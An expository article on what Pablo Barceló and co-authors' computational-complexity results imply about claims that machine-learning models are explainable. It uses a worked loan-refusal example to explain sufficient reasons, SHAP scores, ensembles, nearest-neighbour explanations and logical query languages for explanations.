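# What Pablo Barceló's formal results imply for claims that AI systems are explainable or transparent

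## Is the model interpretable for the question being asked?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can find out why a trained model gives the answers it does. Many practitioners judge it by the type of model. They consider linear models, which add up weighted features, and decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input, interpretable, and they consider deep neural networks black boxes.

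Pablo Barceló is a logician and database theorist who has been a full professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile since 2019, according to ANID, Chile's national research agency. Barceló, Monet and two colleagues (2020) tested whether the usual ranking holds under a precise definition of interpretability. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* measures interpretability by how much computation it takes to answer a question about one of the model's decisions. This fits Barceló's broader view, in the slides of his talk *The Role of Logic in Advancing Machine Learning*, that machine learning "requires solid foundations to be fully deployable" and that logic and the theory of computation can help to supply them.

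### Three questions about one refused loan

The 2020 paper deals with Boolean models, which are classifiers that take n yes/no features, written as 1s and 0s, and return yes or no. A partial instance is an input with some features undefined, and a completion is any full input made by filling them in. If k features are undefined, there are 2^k completions. Most of the difficulty in what follows comes from that number, which is already more than a billion when k is 30.

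Suppose a lender's model grants a loan if x1 AND (x2 OR x3), where x1 is steady income, x2 is collateral and x3 is a guarantor. An applicant with none of the three, written (0,0,0), is refused and asks why. Any answer the lender gives is a local post-hoc explanation, meaning that it explains one decision of a model that has already been trained. Barceló and colleagues replace the loose "why" with explainability queries, which are precisely defined questions about what a model does on an input. Most of their paper is about three of these queries.

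*Minimum change required* is the smallest number of features that must flip to change the decision. This applicant needs two flips, income plus either collateral or a guarantor.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of the input's feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. {x1=0} is one, because the model refuses anyone without a steady income. {x2=0, x3=0} is another, because the model also refuses anyone with neither collateral nor a guarantor. Both are minimal, meaning that neither stays sufficient if any feature is dropped. Only {x1=0} is a *minimum sufficient reason*, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer features. Neither reason shows the applicant how to get the loan, because finding only a job or only a guarantor would still lead to a refusal.

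*Counting completions* means finding how many completions of a partial instance the model accepts. If only x2=0 is fixed, the model accepts one of the four completions, (1,0,1). Reporting this as a 25% chance of approval for people without collateral assumes that income and guarantors are independent of each other and that half of all applicants have each.

### How the comparison works

With three features, anyone can answer all of this from a list of eight inputs. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows as models and inputs grow.

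- Polynomial time contains the problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps below a fixed power of the input's length.
- NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An altered application that gets the loan is such a proof for minimum change required.
- coNP is the mirror image, with short proofs for "no": a single completion with the opposite outcome refutes a claimed sufficient reason.
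- Sigma-2 contains the problems that would fall into NP if a machine could get answers to other NP questions for free. They typically ask whether some choice exists that works against every possible continuation.
- #P contains counting problems, which ask how many valid proofs there are.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that polynomial time is strictly smaller than NP, that NP is strictly smaller than Sigma-2, and that #P is harder still.

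The paper's central definition builds on these beliefs. A class of models C1 is strictly more c-interpretable than a class C2 with respect to a query Q if Q on C1 lies in some complexity class K1, Q on C2 is hard for some complexity class K2, and K1 is strictly contained in K2. In other words, under the standard assumptions, the query is provably easier on C1 than on C2.

Barceló and colleagues apply this to three kinds of model. Free binary decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing branches to merge, but no path may test the same feature twice. A perceptron, the simplest linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs yes if the total is at least zero. A multilayer perceptron is an ordinary neural network with layers of such sums, each followed by the function max(0, x).

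The loan rule can be written as a decision tree, a perceptron or a small neural network. The tree tests income, then collateral, then the guarantor. The perceptron is 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 3 ≥ 0. So c-interpretability is a property of the form in which the rule is written, and the computation needed to answer a query depends on the size of that form. A tree that reproduces a large network may itself be very large.

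The paper's results, with a fourth query for checking a reason that somebody has already proposed, are as follows.

| Query | Free binary decision diagrams (including decision trees) | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Sigma-2-complete |
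| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

### Why some entries are easy and others hard

Minimum change and minimum sufficient reason are both easy to compute for a perceptron because its features can be ranked. Each feature's contribution to the sum is the same whatever the other features are, so one can score every feature by how much its present value supports the decision. For the refused applicant, the scores are 2 for income and 1 each for collateral and the guarantor. The minimum change is found by flipping features from the top of the ranking down until the decision changes. Flipping income brings the total to −1, still a refusal, and flipping collateral as well brings it to 0, an approval, so the minimum change is two features. The minimum sufficient reason is found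 by fixing features from the top down until no values of the remaining features can change the decision. With income fixed at 0, the total cannot rise above −1, so {x1=0} is enough. Both procedures take little more work than sorting a list.

In a neural network the features interact, and no such ranking exists. The hardness proof for minimum change required uses vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of finding the fewest vertices in a graph that together touch every edge. Barceló and colleagues first show that a network can imitate any logical circuit. For example, the unit max(0, 1 − x) acts as NOT, and max(0, x + y − 1) acts as AND. They then build a network with one input per vertex, which accepts exactly when the switched-on vertices touch every edge. If the graph has any edges, this network rejects the all-zero input, and the smallest change that makes it accept is to switch on the vertices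 of a smallest vertex cover. A method that quickly found minimum changes for every neural network would therefore also quickly solve vertex cover and every other problem in NP.

The row for minimum sufficient reasons covers the problem of deciding whether fixing some small set of features guarantees the same decision however the remaining features are filled in. For neural networks, both finding the set and checking every completion are hard, a combination characteristic of Sigma-2 problems. For trees, the check is easy but the search is still hard, so the complexity drops to NP. For perceptrons, both steps are easy.

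### What the table supports

The results mostly support the folk ranking. All four queries are easier to answer for trees than for neural networks. Three are also easier for perceptrons than for neural networks, while counting completions is equally hard for both. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) places the 2020 paper among the earliest studies of its kind and still gives that paper's results for trees and networks as the known results for smallest explanations.

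Neither trees nor perceptrons are better for every question. A perceptron is better for finding the shortest reason for a decision, but a tree is better for exact acceptance counts. The perceptron's weakness at counting is also milder than it appears in the table. It comes from weights with many digits, which let a perceptron encode the problem of counting how many selections of items fit into a knapsack. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in a typical points-based scorecard, exact counting takes polynomial time. Even with long weights, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to any chosen relative precision. Under standard assumptions, neither small weights nor approximation makes counting feasible in polynomial time for neural networks.

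The NP-complete entry for decision trees is the one most at odds with ordinary usage. People call trees interpretable because anyone can follow the path from the root to the decision. That path is always a sufficient reason, but it need not be a short one. If the lender's tree tests collateral first and the guarantor second, the refused applicant's path is "no collateral, no guarantor", which leaves out income, although "no steady income" alone would have been a sufficient reason. The proof shows that finding a shortest sufficient reason can be hard. From any directed graph without cycles, Barceló and colleagues construct a decision tree with one feature per vertex. The sufficient reasons for its all-ones input correspond to the graph's dominating sets, which are sets of vertices with an edge into every vertex outside them. Finding the smallest dominating set is NP-complete even for these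 graphs.

A minimal reason is much easier to compute from a tree. The procedure starts with all the applicant's features, tries removing each in turn, and leaves a feature out if the remaining set still passes the sufficiency check, which the table lists as polynomial. The result depends on the order. Trying income first ends at {x2=0, x3=0}, and trying collateral first ends at {x1=0}. So a supplier with a tree model can truthfully promise a reason with nothing superfluous in it, but promising the shortest possible reason on every tree and every input is a much stronger claim.

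All the hard entries in the 2020 table are conditional. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) states that if P ≠ NP, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. The 2020 table never relied on that hypothesis. The new 3-SAT algorithm is still far slower than polynomial, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) points out that it does not carry over to NP problems in general.

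### Shallow and deep networks

Another common belief is that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones. The table cannot test it, because every hardness result for neural networks already holds at a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterised complexity, which measures how the running time depends on one part of the input, treated as a small number k. Vertex cover, where k is the number of vertices allowed, is solvable in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph, which is manageable for small k even when the graph is large. For clique, which means finding k vertices that are all joined to each other, experts believe that every algorithm has a running time in which k appears in the exponent of the graph's size.

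Problems of the clique kind are classified in hierarchies. The relevant one here is the W(Maj) hierarchy, whose levels correspond roughly to the depth of circuits made of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The theorem covers networks whose weights and biases have a number of digits at most logarithmic in the number of neurons. For every t ≥ 1, the minimum change required query on such networks with 3t + 3 layers is hard for level t and lies within level 3t + 7. The query is therefore within level 10 for 6-layer networks (t = 1) and hard for level 11 for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If the hierarchy is strict, meaning that each level is larger than the one before, then 6-layer networks are strictly more c-interpretable than 36-layer ones for this query.

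This is weaker support than the phrase "shallow networks are more interpretable" suggests. It concerns one query, and the depths have to be far apart. The same formula separates 36 layers from 126 but does not establish a difference between 36 and 100. Even for the 6-layer network, the query is hard for the first level of the hierarchy, so the result does not make that network easy to explain. The assumption is also less familiar than P ≠ NP. The field usually assumes that clique has no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares this assumption to P ≠ NP in importance and uses it to recover bounds that had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The depth result needs the further assumption that the whole majority hierarchy is strict.

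### The authors' own limits

Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how a formal notion of interpretability, c-interpretability, lines up with folk wisdom about a subjective one. They do not present it as the right notion, and they note that most definitions in the literature refer to human beings and their subjective understanding, which theirs leaves out. This omission matters in practice because a computer may quickly find the minimum sufficient reason for a large perceptron's decision, yet that reason may include 200 features, more than any loan officer could take in.

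Barceló and his co-authors also concede that the ranking depends on which queries one picks, and they leave it to future research to find a definition that does not. Their analysis concerns the worst case, and they would like to see finer measures of how hard a class of models is to interpret in practice. It covers only single decisions, although they say the framework extends easily to questions about a model's overall behaviour. In their broader impact statement, they wrote that the mostly theoretical work had no foreseeable societal consequences. Anyone who applies the table to a purchase, a regulation or a court case is therefore drawing their own inference.

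### Ensembles and additive models

Commercial systems often use neither a single tree nor a single perceptron. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, applied the 2020 definition to ensembles, which combine the votes of several smaller models. The best-known kinds are random forests and boosted trees. On all four queries in the table, an ensemble of trees is in the same complexity class as a neural network. Checking a reason is coNP-complete, minimum change required is NP-complete, minimum sufficient reason is Sigma-2-complete, and counting is #P-complete. Showing that a system is built from decision trees therefore does not show that it ranks alongside a single tree.

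The queries stay hard even when every component model has constant size. Limiting the number of components does help if they are trees. For a fixed number of trees, every query in the table except minimum sufficient reason can be answered in polynomial time. The algorithms take roughly m^k steps for k trees with m leaves each, so five trees with 100 leaves each need about ten billion steps, and these algorithms are impractical for a forest of several hundred trees. The paper's practical advice is to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

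Linear models lose their advantage when even a few are combined in an ensemble. With two models, minimum change required is NP-complete and checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. With five, minimum sufficient reason is Sigma-2-complete. The two-model proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up exactly to a target. One linear model can test whether a sum reaches the target, and another can test whether it does not exceed it. Together they can test for equality, a problem that no single ranking of features can solve.

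Generalised additive models are a harder case for the folk view, because their makers offer them as interpretable by design. Such a model applies a separate function to each feature and adds up the results, so a user can plot the effect of a feature such as age as a single curve. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that the complexity of explaining these models depends on the values the features can take and the kind of function used for each feature. If every feature has a short list of possible values, minimum change required and minimum sufficient reason take polynomial time whatever the functions are. If features range over continuous values, both remain polynomial for splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, but when each function is a small neural network or a set of boosted trees, minimum change required is NP-complete and minimum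 sufficient reason is at least coNP-hard.

The reason again involves ranking features, as with the perceptron. To rank the features of an additive model, one needs the highest and lowest value that each curve can reach. One can find these by trying every input value if the feature has only a few, or by calculation if the curve is a spline, but if the curve is a neural network, one has to search for them. Sorting continuous features into bins before training, which many developers of additive models do anyway, therefore makes these two queries tractable. But deciding whether a feature is redundant, meaning that it never affects a decision, takes polynomial time for spline models with continuous features and becomes coNP-complete once the features are binned.

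## What does an explanation given after the decision guarantee?

Many suppliers explain a decision by giving each feature a score. The best known are SHAP scores, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. They are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the players who earned it. SHAP treats the applicant's feature values as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

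### SHAP scores for the refused applicant

For a set S of features, let φ(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary at random. With n features, the score of feature x is

SHAP(x) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ φ(S ∪ {x}) − φ(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out x. The factorials have a simple meaning. If one reveals the applicant's features one at a time in a random order, the score of x is the average change in φ at the moment x appears.

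The lender's rule, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), refuses the applicant (0,0,0). It accepts three of the eight possible inputs, so if the features are independent and each equals 1 half the time, φ starts at 3/8. In two of the six possible orders, income (x1) comes first and φ drops from 3/8 to 0. In two more, income comes second and φ drops from 1/4 to 0. In the last two, φ is already 0 when income is added. Income's score is the average change over the six orders, −5/24. The same calculation gives −2/24 each for collateral and the guarantor. The three scores add up to −9/24, which is the output, 0, minus the average output, 3/8.

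These scores correctly rank income first, but they do not identify the two minimal sufficient reasons for the refusal, {x1=0} and {x2=0, x3=0}, or show that reversing it takes two changes. An applicant who took the largest negative score as advice would find a job, apply again and be refused again.

A score of zero can also mislead. An artificial model that accepts only (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) refuses the input (0,0,0). The scores for this input are 0 for x1, 0 for x2 and −1/4 for x3, so x3 alone seems to explain the refusal. Yet x3=0 does not guarantee a refusal, because the model accepts (1,1,0). Every sufficient reason must also include x1 or x2.

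The scores also depend on the assumed population. If 90% of applicants have a steady income instead of 50%, the refused applicant's scores become −0.375 for income and −0.15 for each of the others, even though the model and the applicant are the same. So a SHAP report guarantees that the scores add up to the gap for a stated population. A supplier who does not state the population has left out part of the explanation.

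### Which models allow exact scores

The formula sums over 2^(n−1) sets, and each φ is an average over many completions. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) found a shortcut for a large class of models, called deterministic and decomposable circuits. These are Boolean circuits in which the branches of an OR are never true at the same time and the branches of an AND share no variables. If the features are independent, the probability of an AND is then the product of its branches' probabilities, and the probability of an OR is their sum. The lender's rule as written doesn't meet these conditions, since x2 and x3 can both be true, but the equivalent rule x1 AND (x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x3)) does, and its probability is 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 3/8.

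The algorithm works upwards from the inputs. At each gate it stores, for every possible size of S, the sum of the expected outputs over all sets of that size, so it never has to list the sets. Ignoring the extra time needed for arithmetic on long numbers, the running time is proportional to the size of the circuit times the square of the number of features. The class includes decision trees and free binary decision diagrams, and the method extends to features with any finite list of values. Arenas and colleagues leave the question of continuous features open.

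Both properties are necessary. If either is missing, computing the scores is #P-hard, even when every feature is an independent coin flip. The proof turns the adding-up property around:

number of accepted inputs = 2^n × (output − sum of the scores).

For the refused applicant, this gives 8 × (0 + 3/8) = 3. A fast method for computing the scores would therefore also give a fast method for counting, which is #P-hard for general circuits. A circuit with only one of the two properties is as general as any other, because one can rewrite every circuit without AND gates, or without OR gates.

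Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved a more general result at about the same time. If features are independent, computing SHAP scores for any model is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing the model's expected value. The expected value can be computed from the SHAP scores, again by the adding-up property. To compute the scores from expected values, they calculate the model's expected value under n + 1 populations, each tilted a little further towards the applicant's own values. The results are values of a polynomial whose coefficients are the sums that SHAP needs, and solving a system of linear equations recovers those coefficients.

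The problem is therefore easy for linear regression and decision trees. It is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units and for logistic regression, which many practitioners regard as transparent.

All of this assumes that features are independent, which is rarely true of real data. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing exact scores is intractable even for trivial classifiers under naive Bayes, the simplest kind of population in which features are related. Computing them is also #P-hard when the population is the set of records in a dataset. A well-known algorithm for decision trees that Lundberg and others published in 2020 is incorrect as stated, and the result for datasets implies, under standard assumptions, that no correction can make it compute exact scores in polynomial time. A claim to provide "exact SHAP values" is therefore plausible for a tree with independent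 features, but much harder to support for the same tree when the features are correlated, as they are among real applicants.

### Approximate scores and rankings

An approximate score would often be good enough, but Arenas and colleagues proved a strong negative result for approximations whose error is measured as a percentage of the true score. The result covers models that accept an input if it matches any combination on a list, where each combination has at most two features and no negations. The lender's rule, (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3), has this form. For these models, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can reliably estimate every SHAP score to within a fixed percentage of its true value, even 90%, unless NP = RP. RP contains the problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with errors on one side only, and complexity theorists widely believe that it is smaller than NP. The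 result holds even when the features are independent coin flips.

For lists of combinations of any length, a fast algorithm can approximate the number of accepted inputs to within any chosen percentage. Approximating SHAP scores this closely is harder, and the reason is easiest to see when negations are allowed. Let F be such a list and x a new feature. For the model "F or x" on an input with x=1, the score of x is zero if F accepts every input and positive otherwise. An estimate within a percentage of zero must be exactly zero, so a good estimator would also decide whether F accepts every input, which is a coNP-complete problem. That problem is trivial for lists without negations, so the proof for them instead builds models whose scores depend on whether a graph contains a large clique.

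Ranking features is no easier. With combinations of up to three features, no efficient randomised algorithm can decide which of two features has the higher score, unless NP = RP. This matters because many reports show only the "top five factors".

The theorem does not rule out estimates with a fixed absolute error. One can repeatedly draw a random order of the features and a random completion, record how revealing x changes the output, and average the changes. For a yes/no model, about 74,000 draws give the score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. That is precise enough to be informative about a score of −5/24, but not to distinguish a score of 0.001 from zero or to rank two features whose scores differ by less than the error. A supplier who reports sampled scores should therefore also report the error, and should not rank features whose scores are that close.

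### Other attribution indices

SHAP is one of many ways to average a feature's contributions. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, asked whether the alternatives are easier to compute. They first considered indices in which the weight of a set S depends only on its size. The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf value, which gives every set the same weight. For the refused applicant, it is −7/32 for income and −3/32 for each of the other two features. These values add up to −13/32, whereas the SHAP values add up to the gap of −12/32.

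Computing any index of this kind reduces to computing the model's expected value under 2n populations. The reverse also holds if the index gives some weight to the empty set, the case where no other feature is known yet. Shapley and Banzhaf values both give it weight, so they are easy to compute for exactly the same models.

The condition on the empty set is necessary. The marginal index measures only a feature's effect when every other feature already has the applicant's value, and it is easy to compute for any model that is easy to run. But changing only one of the refused applicant's three features would not reverse the decision, so the index is 0 for all three and does not explain the refusal at all.

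Banzhaf values have one practical advantage, which is that computing them requires only the difference between two expected values. The same is true of the whole family that Barceló and his co-authors call Bernoulli indices, in which each other feature joins S independently with its own probability. For income, the first expected value is the acceptance rate when x1=0, which is 0. The second is the rate when x1 is random and the other two features each equal 1 a quarter of the time, which is 1/2 × (1 − 9/16) = 7/32. The link to expected values also holds for the indices in the paper that score groups of features. So switching to another standard index may save time, but it does not usually turn a hard class of models into an easy one.

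### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason gives a much firmer guarantee than a score, but it can be long, because a single exception among billions of completions rules out a shorter one. Researchers have therefore relaxed the definition. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, a δ-sufficient reason is a set of the input's feature values for which at least a fraction δ of the completions get the same decision as the input.

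For the refused applicant, {x2=0} has four completions and the model refuses three of them, so it is a 0.75-sufficient reason. If the threshold δ is set too low, the shortest explanation contains no features. The model refuses five of the eight possible inputs, so the empty set qualifies at δ = 0.6.

A minimal sufficient reason is easy to compute for a decision tree, but a minimal δ-sufficient reason is not. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum δ-sufficient reason for every tree, whichever δ is fixed in advance. Under the same condition, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a minimal one for every tree when δ is part of the input.

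The one-at-a-time procedure for finding a minimal reason works because if a set is not sufficient, no smaller set inside it is either. This can fail when sufficiency is probabilistic. Suppose a model accepts (1,1,1) and every input with at most one 1. It accepts five of the eight inputs, so the empty set is a 5/8-sufficient reason for accepting (1,1,1). But if any one feature is dropped from the full input, only one of the two completions is accepted, which is below 5/8. The procedure therefore stops with all three features, even though the empty set is sufficient.

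Two restrictions on the tree make δ-sufficient reasons easier to compute. One is a bounded split number, which means that for every node, at most a constant number of features appear both below that node and elsewhere in the tree. Both minimal and minimum δ-sufficient reasons can then be computed in polynomial time. The other is monotonicity, which means that changing a 0 to a 1 can never turn an acceptance into a refusal. This makes minimal δ-sufficient reasons tractable, because fixing one of a refused applicant's 0s can never lower the share of refusals, so the one-at-a-time procedure works again. The lender's rule is monotone, and a lender could require a whole scoring model to be monotone if more income or collateral should never hurt an applicant.

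### Explaining by similar cases

Some systems explain a decision by showing similar past cases. For instance, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority label of the k closest ones. People usually consider such a model self-explanatory because they can look at the neighbours.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) argues that explaining a decision by showing the nearest stored examples is impractical when each example has hundreds or thousands of features and nobody knows which of them matter. The problem arises even with the lender's rule. If the classifier stores all eight possible applicants, the nearest neighbour of (0,0,0) is an identical applicant who was also refused, which doesn't show whether income, collateral or a guarantor mattered. The paper therefore studies sufficient reasons and counterfactuals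 (nearby inputs with the opposite outcome). How hard these are to find depends on how the classifier measures distance.

| Task, for a fixed odd k | Euclidean (straight-line) distance | Sum of absolute differences | Number of differing yes/no features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual within a given distance | Polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial for k = 1, coNP-complete for k ≥ 3 | Polynomial for k = 1, coNP-complete for k ≥ 3 |
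| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard for k = 1, Sigma-2-complete for k ≥ 3 |

Where the check takes polynomial time, so does finding a minimal sufficient reason. Developers tend to choose a distance for accuracy or convenience, but the choice also affects what they can later promise about explanations. The algorithms for Euclidean distance take roughly n^k steps, which is polynomial only when k is fixed, and under standard assumptions no efficient method for counterfactuals can keep k out of the exponent.

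### How to read a hardness result

The same paper shows that computing explanations can be much faster in practice than in the worst case. For k = 1, Barceló and his co-authors ran general-purpose solvers on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points, and obtained explanations in under two minutes, even for the NP-hard tasks. In one example with 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the closest counterfactual changed 13 pixels to turn a 4 into a 9.

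A hardness theorem means that, under the stated assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm is correct for every model in a class and every input. It does not show that any particular trained model is hard to explain. A supplier who answers a request for an explanation with "this is NP-hard" has therefore not shown that the explanation is infeasible to compute for their system. It is reasonable to ask what happened when they tried to compute it.

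Developers may also be able to change the form of the model. Arenas and colleagues point out that developers can convert some neural networks with binary weights, and some random forests, into equivalent deterministic and decomposable circuits and then compute SHAP scores quickly. The conversion can take a lot of computation, but the same circuit can be used for every later decision.

Random sampling is a workable test of a claimed 0.95-sufficient reason. For any model one can run, about 18,500 random completions are enough to estimate the fraction of all completions that get the same decision, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This holds even for models such as neural networks, where counting those completions to within a small relative error is infeasible. Sampling cannot certify an ordinary sufficient reason, which allows no exceptions, because a sample can easily miss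 one exception among billions of completions.

### Inputs that never occur

Completions include every combination of values, whether or not any real person has it. Suppose that everyone with a guarantor also has collateral. Then no real applicant matches (1,0,1), the only exception to {x2=0} as a reason for refusal, so the 0.75-sufficient reason holds for every real applicant without collateral. But if most real applicants without collateral have both an income and a guarantor, the lender accepts most of them, and 0.75 is far too high.

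An ordinary sufficient reason is safer. If the decision holds for all completions, it holds for the realistic ones, so including impossible inputs can only make the reason longer than necessary. SHAP scores and δ-sufficient reasons lack this guarantee because they average over the impossible inputs. A minimum change can even require a combination of features that no applicant could have.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

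"NP-hard" has never meant "takes exponential time", though many older texts treat the two as synonyms. That usage is now misleading even for 3-SAT. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, up to constants in the exponent, which grows more slowly than any exponential 2^(cn). Computational Complexity explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for subset sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

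The distinction matters in practice. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps for n features is not polynomial, but it needs only about a billion steps for 900 features. One that takes 2^n steps would need 2^900, which is out of reach for any computer. The NP-hardness results above rule out polynomial time if P ≠ NP, but they do not establish which of these cases applies.

P versus NP itself is still open, as Lance Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He also expects the new algorithm will never beat the method behind today's practical SAT solvers, so the refutation does not make explanations faster to compute.

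Two results that rest on parameterised complexity have lost some support: the comparison of shallow and deep networks, and the dependence on k in nearest-neighbour counterfactuals. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that finding a clique of k vertices needs a running time with k in the exponent, and therefore that the first level of the W hierarchy is hard. That argument no longer holds. The new algorithm does not refute its conclusion, but researchers now have to assume it directly.

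## Stating exactly which explanation is wanted

The question of why the applicant was refused has several correct answers, including two minimal sufficient reasons, a minimum change and a set of SHAP scores. A supplier who promises "an explanation" could deliver any of these. Barceló and his co-authors propose that users state which one they want in a language with an exact meaning, and that a computer then find it.

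### Explanations as database queries

In a declarative language such as SQL, a user states what to find, such as customers with overdue bills, and the database system works out how to find it. In an invited talk, *Explainability Queries for ML Models and its Connections with Data Management Problems*, Barceló (2021) suggested that people need similar languages for retrieving explanations from models. In later slides, Barceló says these languages could offer more flexibility for different applications, a clear syntax and meaning, easier access for practitioners, and a path to faster computation.

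*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) rests mainly on the premise that no single notion of explanation suits every user, model and application. It adds that the most informative explanation often combines several notions. Researchers usually design a separate algorithm for each notion. If the notions were expressed in a common language, a faster way to evaluate one operator would speed up every query that uses it.

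The proposal also addresses a weakness of the 2020 comparison of models, whose ranking depends on which queries one picks. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) argues that the complexity of evaluating a whole language gives a more general picture of how interpretable a class of models is.

### FOIL

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduced the group's first language, FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic. FOIL is ordinary first-order logic, with "and", "or", "not", "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), applied to the following ingredients.

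- The objects are all the partial instances. Each feature is 0, 1 or undefined (written ⊥), so the loan example has 3^3 = 27 of them, of which eight are full inputs.
- The subsumption relation r ⊆ a holds if a has every value that r defines. So (0,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (0,0,0) is true and (1,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (0,0,0) is false.
- The predicate Pos(a) holds if a is a full input that the model accepts. For the lender's rule, it holds for (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1).

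Users build everything else from these. For example, Full(a) = ∀b (a ⊆ b → a = b) expresses that a has no undefined features, because nothing can extend it. With a for the applicant, r for the proposed reason and c for a completion, the formula for a sufficient reason is

SR(a, r) = Full(a) ∧ r ⊆ a ∧ ∀c [ (r ⊆ c ∧ Full(c)) → (Pos(a) ↔ Pos(c)) ].

In words, the formula means that a is a full input, r contains only values that a has, and every full input that agrees with r gets the same decision as a. For the refused applicant and r = (0,⊥,⊥), the formula is true because the model refuses all four completions. For r = (⊥,0,⊥), it is false because the model accepts (1,0,1).

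A further clause turns this into a minimal sufficient reason:

SR(a, r) ∧ ∀s [ (s ⊆ r ∧ SR(a, s)) → s = r ].

This is true of both (0,⊥,⊥) and (⊥,0,0), as it should be.

FOIL can also express questions about a whole model. One example in the 2021 paper tests whether any input would get a different decision if only protected features, such as gender or marital status, changed. Arenas and colleagues note that this misses many other forms of bias. The lender's rule has no protected features, so it passes automatically, even if collateral is a stand-in for one.

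### Two limits of FOIL

FOIL can express minimal sufficient reasons but not minimum ones. A useful language should define each notion with a single fixed query that works for models of any size, as Arenas (2024) argues in *A Data Management Approach to Explainable AI*. No FOIL formula defines minimum sufficient reasons for models of every size, even if the only models are decision trees. One could list all the cases by hand for three features, but that list would not cover larger models.

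The proof uses models with two blocks of features, which accept an input if every feature in at least one block is 1. If all the features are 1, each block is a minimal sufficient reason for the acceptance. The lender's rule for refusals has the same structure, with income as one block and collateral and the guarantor as the other. The second block is a minimum reason when the two blocks are equally large, but not when it has one more feature than the first. Any given formula has a fixed number of nested quantifiers, and Arenas and colleagues show that it cannot distinguish a large enough block from one with an extra feature. The formula therefore has the same truth value in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

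The other limit is computational. The 2021 paper already included a simple FOIL query that is NP-hard for decision trees. It tests whether a partial instance has a completion that the model accepts and that is stable, meaning that no single flip changes the decision. (The lender's rule has no stable acceptances, because losing the income always leads to a refusal.)

Later work showed that evaluating FOIL can be much harder than this. NP and Sigma-2 are the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy, in which each further level allows one more switch between "there exists" and "for all". For every level, some fixed FOIL formula is at least as hard to evaluate as any problem in that level, even over decision trees. The proof uses questions like whether the first group of features has a setting such that, for every setting of the second group, some setting of the third leads to acceptance.

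This matters because the authors want to evaluate queries with SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The problem is NP-complete, but solvers are often fast in practice. Under standard assumptions, even a polynomial number of SAT-solver calls isn't enough to evaluate every FOIL query.

### From decision trees to ExplAIner

A better language therefore had to be more expressive than FOIL in one respect and more restricted in another. The 2023 paper added a size comparison, r ⪯ s, which holds if r has no more defined features than s. The strict version, r ≺ s, means that r has fewer. A minimum sufficient reason is then

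SR(a, r) ∧ ∀s [ s ≺ r → ¬SR(a, s) ].

For the refused applicant, (⊥,0,0) fails this test because (0,⊥,⊥) is smaller and also sufficient. The partial instance (0,⊥,⊥) passes because the only smaller one, which has no defined features, is not sufficient.

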